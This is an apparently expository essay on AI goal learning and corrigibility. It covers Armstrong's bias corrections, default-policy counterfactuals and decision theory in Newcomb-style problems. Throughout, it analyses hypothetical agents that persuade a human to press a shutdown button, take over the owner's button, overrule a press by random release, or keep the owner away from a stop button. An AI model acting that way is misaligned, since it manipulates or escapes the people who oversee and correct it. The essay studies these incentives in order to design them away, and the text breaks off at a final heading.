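The causal agent always makes a paperclip. It has seen the coin, but something outside the world has set the button, so the coin is no evidence about the button. The sensible policy ties for first only if α and β are equal, in which case all policies tie. The evidential agent keeps the link between the coin and the button, so it chooses correctly.

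Readers disagreed about whether the causal agent's choice is a fault. One thought it was what a designer wants, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button, and the method is meant to make the agent ignore such effects. Another replied that the example showed the method failing to meet a further aim, that an agent should respond to events that accompany a press without trying to cause one. For example, an agent that sees people preparing to shut it down might reasonably conclude that its goal is wrong and start a safe shutdown at once, rather than do more damage.

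The second reader wants something worthwhile, and the evidential goal provides half of it, since an evidential agent does prepare when it sees people walking towards the button. But E[Ub | press] is the same whether the coin was always going to decide the press or the agent wired the coin to the button that morning. The formula does not distinguish a link the agent found from one it made, so an agent that benefits from the first will also benefit from the second.

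Olah's method uses the actual probability of a press under the policy the agent ends up following to set its weights, whereas Taylor's fixes q in advance. It treats that probability as constant while the agent compares alternatives, so an acceptable policy has to be the best response to the weights it produces. The post tries this on a ten-step game in which the human presses the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. If the human never presses the button, the agent scores a point for each paperclip; otherwise, it scores a point for each step it spends shut down.

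A commenter calculates that the method selects a policy where the agent shuts down at the start with probability 4/9 and otherwise makes paperclips until the human presses the button. Under the method's formula, this policy is worth 50/9 (about 5.6). Its real expected score is 10/9 (about 1.1), because the agent scores 0 when it shuts down unasked and only 2 when the human presses the button. Stopping after seven paperclips would really have scored 7. So under a causal formula, an agent can also credit itself with utility it will never get, even without a lottery, if the formula's weights depend on the agent's own behavior.

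### How Armstrong settled the labels

Armstrong did not originally describe the evidential counterfactual as both biased and influenceable. He was interested in bias, since the lottery depends on it, and he believed his set-up left the agent no other way to affect the outcome. The button works only at one particular time, so he thought the agent could not settle the outcome beforehand with a random process of its own. The goal also refers to one particular physical event, so the agent could not substitute a different event.

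He gave up this view and corrected his post when a reader pointed out that it didn't fit the quantum event or the press. The agent can't affect the quantum event at all, and a robot could decide the press by flipping a coin, without biasing it.

His mistake was natural, because in a small world an agent may be able to influence an event only by biasing it. Suppose the human presses the button half the time, and the agent can also press it but can't prevent a press. The agent can then only make a press more likely, so all of its influence is bias. If the agent can also jam the button, it can toss a fair coin, press after heads and jam after tails. The probability of a press is still 1/2, but the human no longer affects whether it happens. If the human presses three times in ten, a coin weighted to match works the same way. In general, an agent that can both raise and lower an event's probability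 can also take control of the event without changing its probability. Any agent capable enough to worry about will be able to both raise and lower the probability that an ordinary button is pressed.

### Adding the bias back

In the same post, Armstrong proposed fixing the bias by correcting the weights the agent gives its goals while leaving its beliefs about the world unchanged.

Let X(h) be the weight on Ub after history h, so that X is 1 once the agent has seen a press and 0 once it has seen that there was no press. Before that, X(h) should be the probability of a press. But if the agent can bias the press, that probability depends on what the agent does next. A reader who tried to apply the method to a simple shutdown problem got stuck because the probability had no definite value. Armstrong responded by fixing a policy π₀ and letting X(h) be the probability of a press if the agent follows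 π₀.

The corrected weight X′ starts out equal to X. Whenever the agent takes an action a after history h, we calculate

B(h, a) = X′(h) − Σ P(o | h, a) · X(hao)

where the sum runs over the possible next observations o. This is the gap between the present corrected weight and the average that the original weight will have after the action. We then add the gap to every possible result:

X′(hao) = X(hao) + B(h, a)

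The average of the new weights is X′(h), so X′ passes the one-step test for an unbiased event whatever the agent does. For example, suppose the original and corrected weights are both 0.5, and a conversation with the human would change the original weight to 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability. The average is 0.6, so the conversation raises the probability of a press by 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from each result gives corrected weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The agent still learns from the conversation, because the two results are as far apart as before, but on average the conversation no longer favours Ub.

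The formula sometimes gives corrected weights below 0 or above 1. Armstrong then uses the set of weights with the smallest average squared distance from the formula's weights, among sets whose weights all lie between 0 and 1 and still average X′(h). Setting every weight to X′(h) meets these constraints, so at least one such set always exists, and exactly one is closest.

The lottery needs this second procedure. Before the agent builds its device, the weight on Ub is 1/2. If a press happens only when the ticket wins, the original weight will be 1 with probability one in a million and otherwise 0, so B is 0.499999. Adding B to the original weight would give 1.499999 after a win and 0.499999 after a loss. The constraints cap the first at 1, so the weight after a loss rises to about 0.4999995 to keep the average at 1/2.

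The agent now has a one-in-a-million chance of getting 100. If the ticket loses, the agent divides its concern almost equally between two goals worth at most 10 each, so it expects at most 10. The plan is therefore worth no more than 10.00009, compared with 55 under the evidential goal. The agent never treats a win as likelier than it is in this calculation, and Armstrong notes that its bets will be accurate.

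### The price of the correction

An agent with corrected weights no longer does exactly what the button indicates. After the losing ticket the button is up, so the agent should be pursuing Ua alone, but it gives half its weight to Ub. Armstrong acknowledges that accumulated bias can leave the agent with a different goal from the one people wanted it to have. He adds that this will usually discourage the agent from biasing anything, because the agent tends to do better when people agree with its goal.

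The persuasion example supports his claim. Suppose again that Ub is worth 10 if the agent pursues it and Ua is worth 2, that work on one goal achieves nothing for the other, and that persuasion raises the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.9. The correction sets the weight on Ub to 0 without a press and to 5/9 after one, since 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. After a press, the agent does best by pursuing Ub, which now counts for only 5/9 × 10, or about 5.56. Its expected total is 0.9 × 5.56 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.2.

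| | Leave the human alone | Persuade the human |
|---|---|---|
| Goal follows the button directly | 6 | 9.2 |
| Evidential goal | 6 | 6 |
| Corrected weights | 6 | 5.2 |

The agent loses by persuading because it ends up with a mixture of goals and can pursue only one of them. In general, an agent's best score on a mixture of two goals is never more than the same mixture of its best scores on each goal alone. Here, if the agent could do both jobs fully, the mixture after a press would be worth 5/9 × 10 + 4/9 × 2, or about 6.44. Even then its total would be only 6, which it can get by leaving the human alone. So if the agent would have learned from the button exactly which goal to pursue anyway, biasing the button can't help, unless the biasing action also makes one of the goals easier to achieve.

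After the persuasion, the agent may have a reason to overrule the human. Suppose the human has pressed the button and the agent, which now gives Ub a weight of 5/9, can still release it. If the agent releases it with probability 4/9, the original weight will be 1 or 0 with an average of 5/9, so the bias is zero and the correction doesn't change the new weights. The agent then has a single goal again, whether or not it releases the button, and expects 6.44 instead of 5.56.

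Armstrong's defence is that late manipulation of this kind only undoes, on average, what the agent did earlier. The probability does return to 0.9 × 5/9 = 1/2, but that doesn't undo what happened to the human. An agent talked her into pressing the button, and then a weighted coin decided whether her press would stand. Armstrong was unsure how several actions that each changed the probability a lot would work out in a particular case, though on average they should have no effect. He planned to penalise bias in a later method.

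He also mentions a simpler repair, which adds the bias back every time and lets the weights leave the range from 0 to 1. This still gives the agent a definite reward to maximise, as it did in the child's career example, where the weights were 3/2 and −1/2. In the persuasion example, the weight on Ub would be 0.6 after a press and −0.4 without one, and the weight on Ua would be 0.4 or 1.4 respectively. Without a press, the agent would therefore be rewarded for making Ub turn out badly. If it could drive Ub down to −20 while it pursued Ua, it would score 1.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 10.8, and persuading the human would be worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10.8 = 6.48. That is more than the 6 it gets by leaving her alone, so letting the weights leave the range from 0 to 1 can give the agent a reason to persuade her.

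### A correction of zero

The household robot can take over its owner's button without triggering any correction. Before the delivery arrives, the weight on cooking is 1/2. If the robot presses the button exactly when groceries come, the weight will be 1 or 0 with equal chances. The average is 1/2, so B is 0 and the corrected weights equal the original ones. The robot still expects 20 if it takes over the button and 15 if it leaves the button to its owner.

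This doesn't depend on the owner's habits matching the warehouse coin. Suppose she would press the button on only three days in ten. The robot can match that rate by pressing it on 60 per cent of the days when groceries come and on no others. It then does the favoured task on eight days out of ten and expects 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18. The correction is again zero, and the robot does better than the 15 it would get if its owner decided.

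The repair therefore turns a biased event into an unbiased one that the agent can still influence. The weights already average correctly at every step, yet the robot still has its motive. To remove it, the weights would have to depend on something the robot can't replace. Armstrong proposes asking what the owner would have done if the robot had followed a default policy.

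## Asking what would have happened under a default policy

The household robot took over its owner's button because its goal depended on the button's position, no matter who had set it. Suppose its goal depends instead on whether the owner would have pressed the button if the robot had left it alone. The robot can still press the button, but this doesn't change what the owner would have done, so the robot gains nothing by it.

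A default policy is a fixed policy, such as "leave the button alone", that the designer uses to define what would have happened if the agent had not acted as it did. Armstrong and O'Rourke show how to use such a policy to replace any event the agent can bias with one it cannot.

### The instruction in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea using an envelope that holds a note with a goal for a new agent. If the designer tells the agent to pursue the goal that was in the envelope an hour ago, the agent's goal is uninfluenceable. The agent can read or burn the note, but it can't change what the note said an hour ago. If the designer tells it to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the goal is biased, because the agent can put an easy goal in the envelope.

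The designer could instead tell the agent to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. The goal is therefore uninfluenceable again, although it depends on a decision that nobody has made yet. The agent may not need to wait the full hour, because if it finds a draft on somebody's desk, it may be able to work out what that person would have written.

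### From a default to a probability

Let X be the original event and π₀ the default policy. For each initial state s, we first calculate how probable X would be if the agent followed π₀:

f(s) = Σ P(H | s, π₀) · X(H)

where the sum runs over the complete histories. The agent doesn't know the initial state, so we then average over its beliefs. After the history h that it has actually reached, the new event Y has the probability

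Y(h) = Σ P(s | h) · f(s)

where the sum runs over the initial states. The agent's reward is Y · R1 + (1 − Y) · R0, where R1 is the reward function for "X happens" and R0 the one for "X does not happen".

The agent's own policy appears nowhere in Y(h). The designer chose π₀, so f(s) is the same whatever the agent does, and P(s | h), as before, does not depend on the agent's policy. Y therefore has exactly the form that defines an uninfluenceable event. (In one expression of a 2018 revision, Armstrong and O'Rourke print π where they mean π₀. Read literally, this would make f(s) depend on the agent's own policy and bring the bias back, but their proof uses the default.)

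Suppose the household robot's default is to leave the button alone, so that f(s) is 1 if the owner would press it for cooking and 0 if she wouldn't. As before, the delivery makes one task worth 20 and the other 10, and she is equally likely to want either. If the robot leaves the button to her, it learns which task she wants and expects 15. If it takes over the button, it never learns what she would have done, so each task keeps a weight of 1/2. Its best option is then the task worth 20, which gives an expected value of 1/2 × 20 = 10. The robot and the owner therefore each lose 5 units when it takes over, whereas before the robot gained 5.

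The default policy also removes the agent's incentive to persuade the human to press the button. In the earlier example, Ub is worth 10, Ua is worth 2, and persuasion raises the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.9. If persuasion never deters anyone who would have pressed anyway, five presses in nine would have happened without it, so the agent gives Ub a weight of 5/9 after a press and 0 otherwise. The correction for bias produced the same weights, and persuasion again lowers the agent's expected total from 6 to 5.2. But the corrected agent could recover some of this loss by releasing the button at random after the human had pressed it. With a default policy, releasing the button doesn't help the agent, because it doesn't change whether the human would have pressed it unprompted.

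### Checking everyone's identification

For the concert robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke use the default policy "always check identification". Under this policy, a customer would reach the bar with a wristband if and only if they were old enough to drink. The new event is therefore "this customer is old enough". At the bar, the robot gains a point for serving someone old enough and loses one for serving someone too young, whether or not they have a wristband. The penalties at the door stay the same.

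Consider a customer who looks old enough, and so is old enough with probability 2/3. If the robot hands over a wristband, there is a 1 in 300 chance that a human will check the customer, find that they are too young, and penalise the robot. The robot then knows not to serve them. Otherwise it serves them and scores 2/3 − 1/3 × 99/100 = 101/300 on average. If a customer looks too young, the robot refuses the wristband and serves them only if a check shows that it was wrong. The averages over all customers are:

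| Policy at the door | Expected penalty | Expected reward at the bar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the customer's looks | 0.003 | 0.170 | 0.167 |
| Give everyone a wristband | 0.005 | 0.168 | 0.163 |
| Give no one a wristband | 0.005 | 0.168 | 0.163 |
| Ask everyone for identification | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The robot now does best by giving wristbands to the customers who look old enough. It no longer gains by handing out extra wristbands, because a wristband doesn't change a customer's age.

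Unlike the causal repair, this one also gives the robot a good reason to find out a customer's age, because knowing it raises the robot's total by 1/3 of a point before subtracting the penalty for asking. The robot still doesn't ask at the original penalty of a full point, but if the penalty were a quarter of a point, it would ask everybody and score 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 instead of 1/6.

The default policy would score −0.5 here, but the robot never has to follow it. A designer can therefore define the goal using a check that is impractical to carry out, and let the agent estimate its result from evidence that is easier to get.

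### A question with a known answer

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on their grid version of the child's problem. The grid is four squares wide and three high. From the starting square, the money is one step north, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has taken ten steps.

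They trained two kinds of agent by Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation and revises it after every attempt. The standard agent, as before, adopts the first answer it hears. The other agent's goal uses the default policy "east, east, east", which leads to the mother and then into the wall. Its correct career is therefore whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asks her. Armstrong and colleagues ran the training 1,000 times for each setup. The learned policies had these values:

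| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Default-policy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two rows, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, and it takes the money without asking when both parents would say "doctor". The default-policy agent does neither, because its goal depends on what the mother would say, whether or not it has heard her. It walks straight to the money if she would say "banker" and straight to the stethoscope if she would say "doctor".

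When the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It scores 5.2 if the parents agree. If they disagree, which happens half the time, it pursues the wrong career by the mother's standard and scores −0.3. Its true average is therefore (5.2 − 0.3) / 2 = 2.45. The default-policy agent takes two extra steps to ask the mother and scores 5.0.

These experiments are toy illustrations. The best policies are walks short enough to evaluate by hand, so the experiments mainly confirm that a simple learning algorithm finds them. The third row also depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the designer had chosen "go west" as the default, the father's answer would have been correct, and both agents would have asked him and scored 5.2. Nothing in the example makes the mother a better authority than the father, so the standard agent's loss in that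 row comes from the designer's choice of default.

The first row doesn't depend on this choice in the same way, because the standard agent's detour scores lower for both careers. Going straight to the money scores 9.9 for a banker and −0.1 for a doctor, while going by way of the mother scores 9.5 and −0.5. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. One policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if every history it could produce scores lower than every history the other could produce, according to every reward function the learning process might select.

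This is the loss in their theorem about replacing the reward functions of a biased process. With two reward functions, bias allows this loss because at some point one action gives R1 a higher expected weight than another action does, whatever the agent does afterwards. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.5, R1 is replaced with a constant reward of 100 and R0 with a constant reward of 0, and both deduct 1 if the agent takes the first action. The first action then scores 59 and the second 50, so the agent takes the first, although doing so loses a point under either reward function.

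The theorem doesn't cover the other two failures. Taking the money without asking is bad for a doctor but good for a banker, so it is a sacrifice by only one of the two standards. When the parents answer independently, the process is unbiased, but the standard agent still loses more than half of what it could have scored by the mother's standard.

### Choosing the default

Armstrong and O'Rourke mention two standard defaults. One is an inactive agent, so that the real agent pursues the goal people would have chosen if it had done nothing. The other is an agent that only follows a script for finding out about the event, as in the concert example.

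The construction makes the event uninfluenceable whichever default policy the designer chooses, even a bad one. If the default is to jam the button, the human would never have managed to press it, so the agent pursues Ua forever. A default policy for learning the goal can fail less visibly. If it questions people so persistently that they would agree to anything, the agent's goal is whatever they would have agreed to. The agent has no reason to actually manipulate anyone, but its goal would still depend on the manipulation that would have happened under the default policy.

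An inactive default avoids this, but the hypothetical world becomes less like the real one over time. After the household robot has cooked for ten years, it has to work out what its owner would want today if it had stood idle all that time. She might have hired a cook and had no use for the button. A designer could restart the default every morning to keep the two worlds similar, but then what the robot did yesterday could affect its goal today.

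The agent also has to estimate what would have happened, and the designer has to define the event precisely. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if the learning process is "asking a parent", somebody has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can connect with the world. They accept that an uninfluenceable process requires people to settle a lot rigorously in advance.

### A press that counts only as evidence

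The most serious drawback, which Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge, is that people can no longer actually control the agent through the event. The agent considers how people would have responded to the default policy, so it ignores any different response to its real behaviour. An actual button press matters to it only as evidence of what people would have done under the default policy.

That may be enough if the button expresses a wish the owner had anyway, such as wanting lunch. But the button might instead tell the robot to stop. If the default is to do nothing, nobody would ever have pressed it, because there would have been nothing to stop. The robot therefore gives the goal of stopping a weight of 0. If it then starts to clean an oil painting with bleach and the owner presses the button, its goal doesn't change. If the button also cuts the robot's power, the robot has a reason to keep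 her away from it.

If the default policy has the robot describe a plan to its owner and wait for her answer, then in the hypothetical world she responds to the plan the default describes, not to what the robot is actually doing. No choice of default can solve this problem. If the event responded to the robot's actual behavior, the robot could influence it, which the construction is meant to prevent.

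The default policy's greatest weakness compared with Taylor's die is that the agent need not obey a real press. An agent with the die obeys a real press even if its own behaviour provoked it, but bets badly because it ignores most of the actual probability. An agent with a default policy gives every case its true probability, so it would pay no more than 0.05 for the ticket on a failed press. The default policy is therefore better suited to learning what people want than to letting them change their minds about the agent.

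### Which model of the world

The formula averages over initial states, so its result depends on what the initial state includes. Armstrong's statements on this appear to conflict. With O'Rourke, he allows the designer to use any model equivalent to the real one, meaning that a single agent could not tell the two apart. But elsewhere he says the construction can give different results in two models that are counterfactually equivalent, meaning that even several agents comparing notes could not tell them apart.

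Suppose the robot can wait for its owner, who will write "cook" or "tidy" on a piece of paper with equal chances, or can toss a fair coin and write the result itself. The default is to wait. Here are three models of this situation:

| Model | Weight on cooking after waiting and reading "cook" | Weight on cooking after the robot's coin says "cook" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance settles the owner's choice and the coin later | 1/2 | 1/2 |
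| The initial state settles them separately | 1 | 1/2 |
| The initial state settles them, and they always match | 1 | 1 |

A single robot could not tell these models apart, because it either waits or tosses the coin, and it sees each word half the time either way. The weights are also unbiased in every row, since the average is 1/2 whatever the robot does. Armstrong and O'Rourke are therefore right that any equivalent model works if all we want is an unbiased event, but this doesn't mean that every model gives the same event.

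The first two models are counterfactually equivalent, yet they give different weights after the robot waits. The first has only one initial state, and f(s) is 1/2. The robot follows the default exactly and reads what its owner wrote, but still learns nothing about its goal, because the formula treats the owner's choice as a new chance event that might have turned out differently in the supposed world. Armstrong's warning applies to pairs of models like these.

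The third model has the opposite fault. Its coin is perfect evidence of what the owner would have written, so the robot can toss the coin instead of waiting and treat the result as her decision. The default policy was meant to remove this kind of interference. The third model is equivalent to the second but not counterfactually equivalent, because two robots in the same house, one waiting and one tossing, would sometimes get different answers in the second model but never in the third.

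The two statements are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that the designer should put every chance event into the initial state and accept only models that are counterfactually equivalent to the original. Once everything after the initial state is deterministic, Y(h) depends only on the joint probability that one agent would see h and another, following the default in the same world, would see X happen. Counterfactual equivalence preserves these joint probabilities, so all such models give the same weights. By Armstrong's theorem on deterministic redescriptions, the designer can always find such a model in principle. But the designer has to know how the owner's choice and the coin are related, and a robot that can only observe one or the other will never collect the data to show this.

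## When the event depends on a prediction of the agent's choice

A default policy makes an event uninfluenceable only if the initial state of the world doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke build this assumption into their models by drawing the initial state from a probability distribution that doesn't depend on the policy. In the causal graphs of Armstrong and colleagues, the environment and the policy have no arrow between them and no common cause. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call a model dualistic if the environment has no information about the agent except through the agent's actions. Such a model suits a program that plays chess, but not an agent whose owner or opponent has predicted what it will do.

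In a dualistic model, learning the agent's policy and setting it from outside have the same effect on every probability, so the definitions of bias and influence didn't need to distinguish between them. When somebody predicts the agent's choice, the two effects can differ, and the definitions need to specify which one applies.

### One box or two

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

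In Everitt and colleagues' version, the box is equally likely to be full or empty before we know anything about the choice, and the choice matches the prediction 99 times in 100. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the box is full is 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. Conditioning on the choice therefore gives these values:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

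Intervening on the choice cuts its link with whatever the predictor relied on, so the probability of a full box stays at 0.5. The expected value is then $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both. (One line of the paper's appendix gives the second figure as 500,500, but a later table has the correct one.) Taking both is better by $1,000 for any probability p that the box is full, because one box is worth $1,000,000p and both are worth $1,000,000p + $1,000.

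Philosophers disagree about what to do. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. The disagreement arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, because with these prizes the evidential agent takes one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues think similar situations are fairly common, since employers predict whether employees are trustworthy and parents predict what their children intend. Someone who can read an artificial agent's source code may predict it much better.

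### A box that seems biased but uninfluenceable

Let X be the event that the opaque box is full. Its probability is 0.99 if the agent's policy is to take one box and 0.01 if its policy is to take both, so the agent seems able to bias X. But the predictor closed the box yesterday, and nothing the agent does can change what is in it. X fits the formula for an uninfluenceable event, with f(s) = 1 for initial states in which the box is full and 0 for the others. The agent therefore seems able to bias an uninfluenceable event, which is the one combination that was supposed to be impossible.

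The puzzle comes from mixing two kinds of supposition. (This is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.)

| How we suppose the policy | Probability of a full box if the agent takes one box, or both | Does the initial state vary with the policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.99, or 0.01 | Yes | Biased and influenceable |
| Intervening | 0.5, or 0.5 | No | Unbiased and uninfluenceable |

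We called the box biased because of the probabilities in the first row, and uninfluenceable because of the answer about the initial state in the second row. Each row alone gives a permitted combination.

This holds for other events too. Suppose that facts s determine an event's probability f(s), and that the probability of s is the same under every policy. Then the event's expected probability, Σ P(s | π) · f(s), is also the same for every policy π. We can calculate P(s | π) by conditioning or by intervening, as long as we use the same method to decide whether the facts vary with the policy. So an event that is uninfluenceable in one sense is also unbiased in that sense. The formula for an uninfluenceable event used the initial state for s, which worked only because the initial state didn't depend on the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the initial state does depend on the policy if we calculate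 by conditioning.

The kind of supposition an agent uses when it chooses its acts matters to its designer. Suppose the household robot's goal is whatever its owner wrote on a note last night. She wrote "cook" if she expected the robot to wash the windows before reading the note, and "tidy" if she didn't. Cooking is worth 10 to the robot and tidying is worth 6, while washing the windows subtracts 1 from its utility. The owner predicts correctly nine times in ten, and the two notes are equally likely beforehand.

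| | Wash the windows | Leave them |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential robot | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 − 1 = 8.6 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 |
| Causal robot | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 |

The evidential robot washes the windows because doing so is evidence that the note says what the robot wants it to say. The designer tied the goal to a past event so that the robot could not gain by influencing it, but this works only if the robot chooses using causal counterfactuals or the note doesn't depend on a prediction of the robot's choice.

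Taylor's die is safe for both robots, as long as it is truly random and nobody loads it according to a prediction. The event defined by a default policy is less safe, because it depends on what the owner is like. If she also programmed the robot, her temperament may have shaped both its policy and her wishes. An evidential robot could then treat its own acts as evidence of what she would have wanted.

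### Conditioning on one action or on a whole policy

Newcomb's problem involves a single choice, but most agents act many times. Everitt and colleagues extend both decision theories to a sequence of actions and observations. Their model includes a hidden state s, which holds information about the agent that the agent cannot see, such as the predictor's prediction. Three kinds of agent form different beliefs about s when they work out what they will observe next:

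| Agent | Belief about the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(s given the history and the next action) |
| Policy-evidential | P(s given the history and the whole remaining policy) |
| Causal | P(s given the history) |

All three agents treat their past actions as evidence. The action-evidential agent also treats the action it is about to take as evidence, and the policy-evidential agent includes everything it would do later, even in situations that may never arise. Those later actions are also direct evidence about the next observation, so the policy-evidential agent may disagree with the other two even when all three know the hidden state. There is only one causal version because an action set by an intervention is not evidence about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole remaining policy gives the next observation the same probability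 as intervening on the next action alone.

The two evidential agents come apart if the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. With the same 99% accuracy, the policies have these values:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
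| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

For the action-evidential agent, deciding to look gives no evidence about the prediction, so it expects to find the million half the time. For the policy-evidential agent, a plan to take one box whatever it sees is strong evidence that it will see the million. But it can't keep to this plan, because once it has seen the million, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. Everitt and colleagues allow only policies that the agent would still follow at every later step, so if it looks, it will take both boxes, and it values looking at $11,000. Both evidential agents therefore refuse to look. By these figures, the policy-evidential agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing what is in the box. The causal agent takes both boxes either way, so it doesn't care whether it looks.

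This difference also causes two otherwise equivalent tests for bias to give different results. Suppose both boxes are transparent, so the agent always sees the million or its absence before it chooses. If only the next action counts as evidence, the probability of a full box starts at 1/2, moves to 1 or 0 with equal chances, and stays there, so the event passes the one-step averaging test. But the probability from the start is 0.99 given a policy of always taking one box and 0.01 given a policy of always taking both, so the event fails the other test. The proof that the two tests agree assumed that the probability of the next observation depends on the next action and not on the agent's later actions. That assumption is false when there is a predictor, so an evidential definition of bias has to specify whether it conditions on an action or on a policy.

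The causal agent may pay a lot to influence a prediction before it is made. In another variation, the agent can spend $300,000 on a contract that obliges it to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. It signs if it can do so before the predictor acts. The contract makes it better off taking only the opaque box, so the predictor fills the box and the agent ends up with $700,000, compared with the $501,000 it expects without a contract. The evidential agents expect $990,000 without a contract, so they don't sign. Even on the causal reading, therefore, the box is biased and influenceable until the predictor makes her prediction.

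The causal reading also depends on what the modeller puts in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show how to rewrite any of their models with a single hidden state, without changing the probability of anything the agent does or observes. The rewriting makes no difference to the evidential agents, but it can change the causal agent's choice. In the rewritten Newcomb's problem, the intervention has nothing left to hold fixed, so the causal agent takes one box. The juror in Verona had a similar difficulty because the observed correlations didn't determine the direction of the causal arrows. Everitt and colleagues call it an open question how to decide in general which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

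### A bookmaker and a bridge

The researcher Abram Demski thinks causal and evidential expectations should not differ. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he claims he can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

Such a difference can cost an agent money. Suppose a causal agent has not yet decided how many boxes to take, and thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as not. A bookmaker offers to buy a ticket from it for $1. The ticket pays $10 if the box is full, and the bookmaker will cancel the sale unless the agent takes both boxes. Given that the agent takes both, the box has a 1% chance of being full and the ticket is worth only $0.10, so the agent sells. When the agent is about to choose, the bookmaker offers to sell it an identical ticket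 for $4 if it takes both boxes. By the causal calculation this ticket is worth $5, so the agent buys. The payouts on the two tickets cancel out, and the agent has lost $3 whatever the box contains.

An agent that foresaw the second offer would refuse the first. But it would still pay $4 for a ticket that it values at ten cents given that it takes both boxes. A better defence is that a causal agent usually knows it will take both boxes. Both methods then give a probability of about 1% that the box is full. They still disagree about the act the agent won't perform, but no bet on that act ever pays out, so the bookmaker can't exploit the difference.

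Demski sees this as a problem for learning. He imagines an agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a perfect predictor, with $1 in the first box and possibly $10 in the second. If the agent takes only the second box and gets $10, the causal hypothesis implies that it would have got $11 by taking both. If it takes both and gets $1, the hypothesis implies that the second box was already empty. The agent never sees what the other choice would have brought, so it can hold the causal hypothesis forever, even though it gets more money when it takes only the second box. Demski considers this pathological, but leaves open whether one could justify it.

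Demski doesn't simply adopt evidential theory either, because of a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge and nothing by staying put. If the agent crosses because of a fault in its own logic, a troll will blow up the bridge, leaving the agent with −10. An evidential agent that reasons about its own program can prove that if it crosses, the bridge will blow up. It therefore never crosses, whatever it believed beforehand, although it could have crossed safely. Demski proposes calculating counterfactual expectations separately from conditional ones, so that the two agree in real situations but may disagree inside a hypothetical argument such as this proof. He has not yet constructed a theory that does this.

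### Urges and blackmail

Evidential agents also seem to go wrong in more ordinary cases. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people ill and attracts them to cats. Half the population is infected, and 80% of infected people would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of healthy people. Petting has a utility of 1 and the illness has a utility of −10. An evidential agent values petting at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not petting at 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so it doesn't pet the kitten. A causal agent values them at −4 and −5, so it does. Petting doesn't cause infection, and Everitt and colleagues consider the causal agent's choice correct. Because they also think taking one box is correct in Newcomb's problem, they conclude that neither theory is satisfactory.

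A defender of evidential theory can reply that the agent has left out evidence. The parasite presumably affects people's choices by giving them an urge to pet cats, and the agent can notice this urge before it acts. Suppose that 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people feel the urge, and that whether someone then pets a cat gives no further evidence about infection. An agent that feels the urge has an 80% chance of being infected whatever it does, so petting is worth −7 and not petting −8. Without the urge, the values are −1 and −2. The evidential agent therefore pets the kitten in both cases, as the causal agent does.

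This defence works when a common cause produces the correlation and the agent can observe either that cause or an effect of it that accounts for the link between the cause and the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent would therefore take both boxes if it could observe everything the predictor had relied on.

It fails in a case called XOR blackmail, which Demski lists among the problems that his proposal doesn't solve. Suppose your house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor who is practically never wrong finds out whether you have them. She sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if either you have termites or you will pay when you get the letter, but not both. The letter explains this. Once you have received it, paying is almost conclusive evidence that you have no termites, and refusing is almost conclusive evidence that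 you do. An evidential agent therefore pays.

But paying doesn't get rid of termites. People who would pay have termites as often as people who would refuse, and they also lose $1,000 in the 99% of cases in which they have none, an average loss of $990. The correlation exists because the letter is an effect of both the termites and the predicted payment, and the agent is considering only cases in which the letter arrived. There is no common cause on which the agent could condition. Considering whole policies would help before the letter comes, since the agent would plan to refuse. But once the letter has arrived, the policy-evidential agent conditions on it and pays as well.

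### Betting on what the past determined

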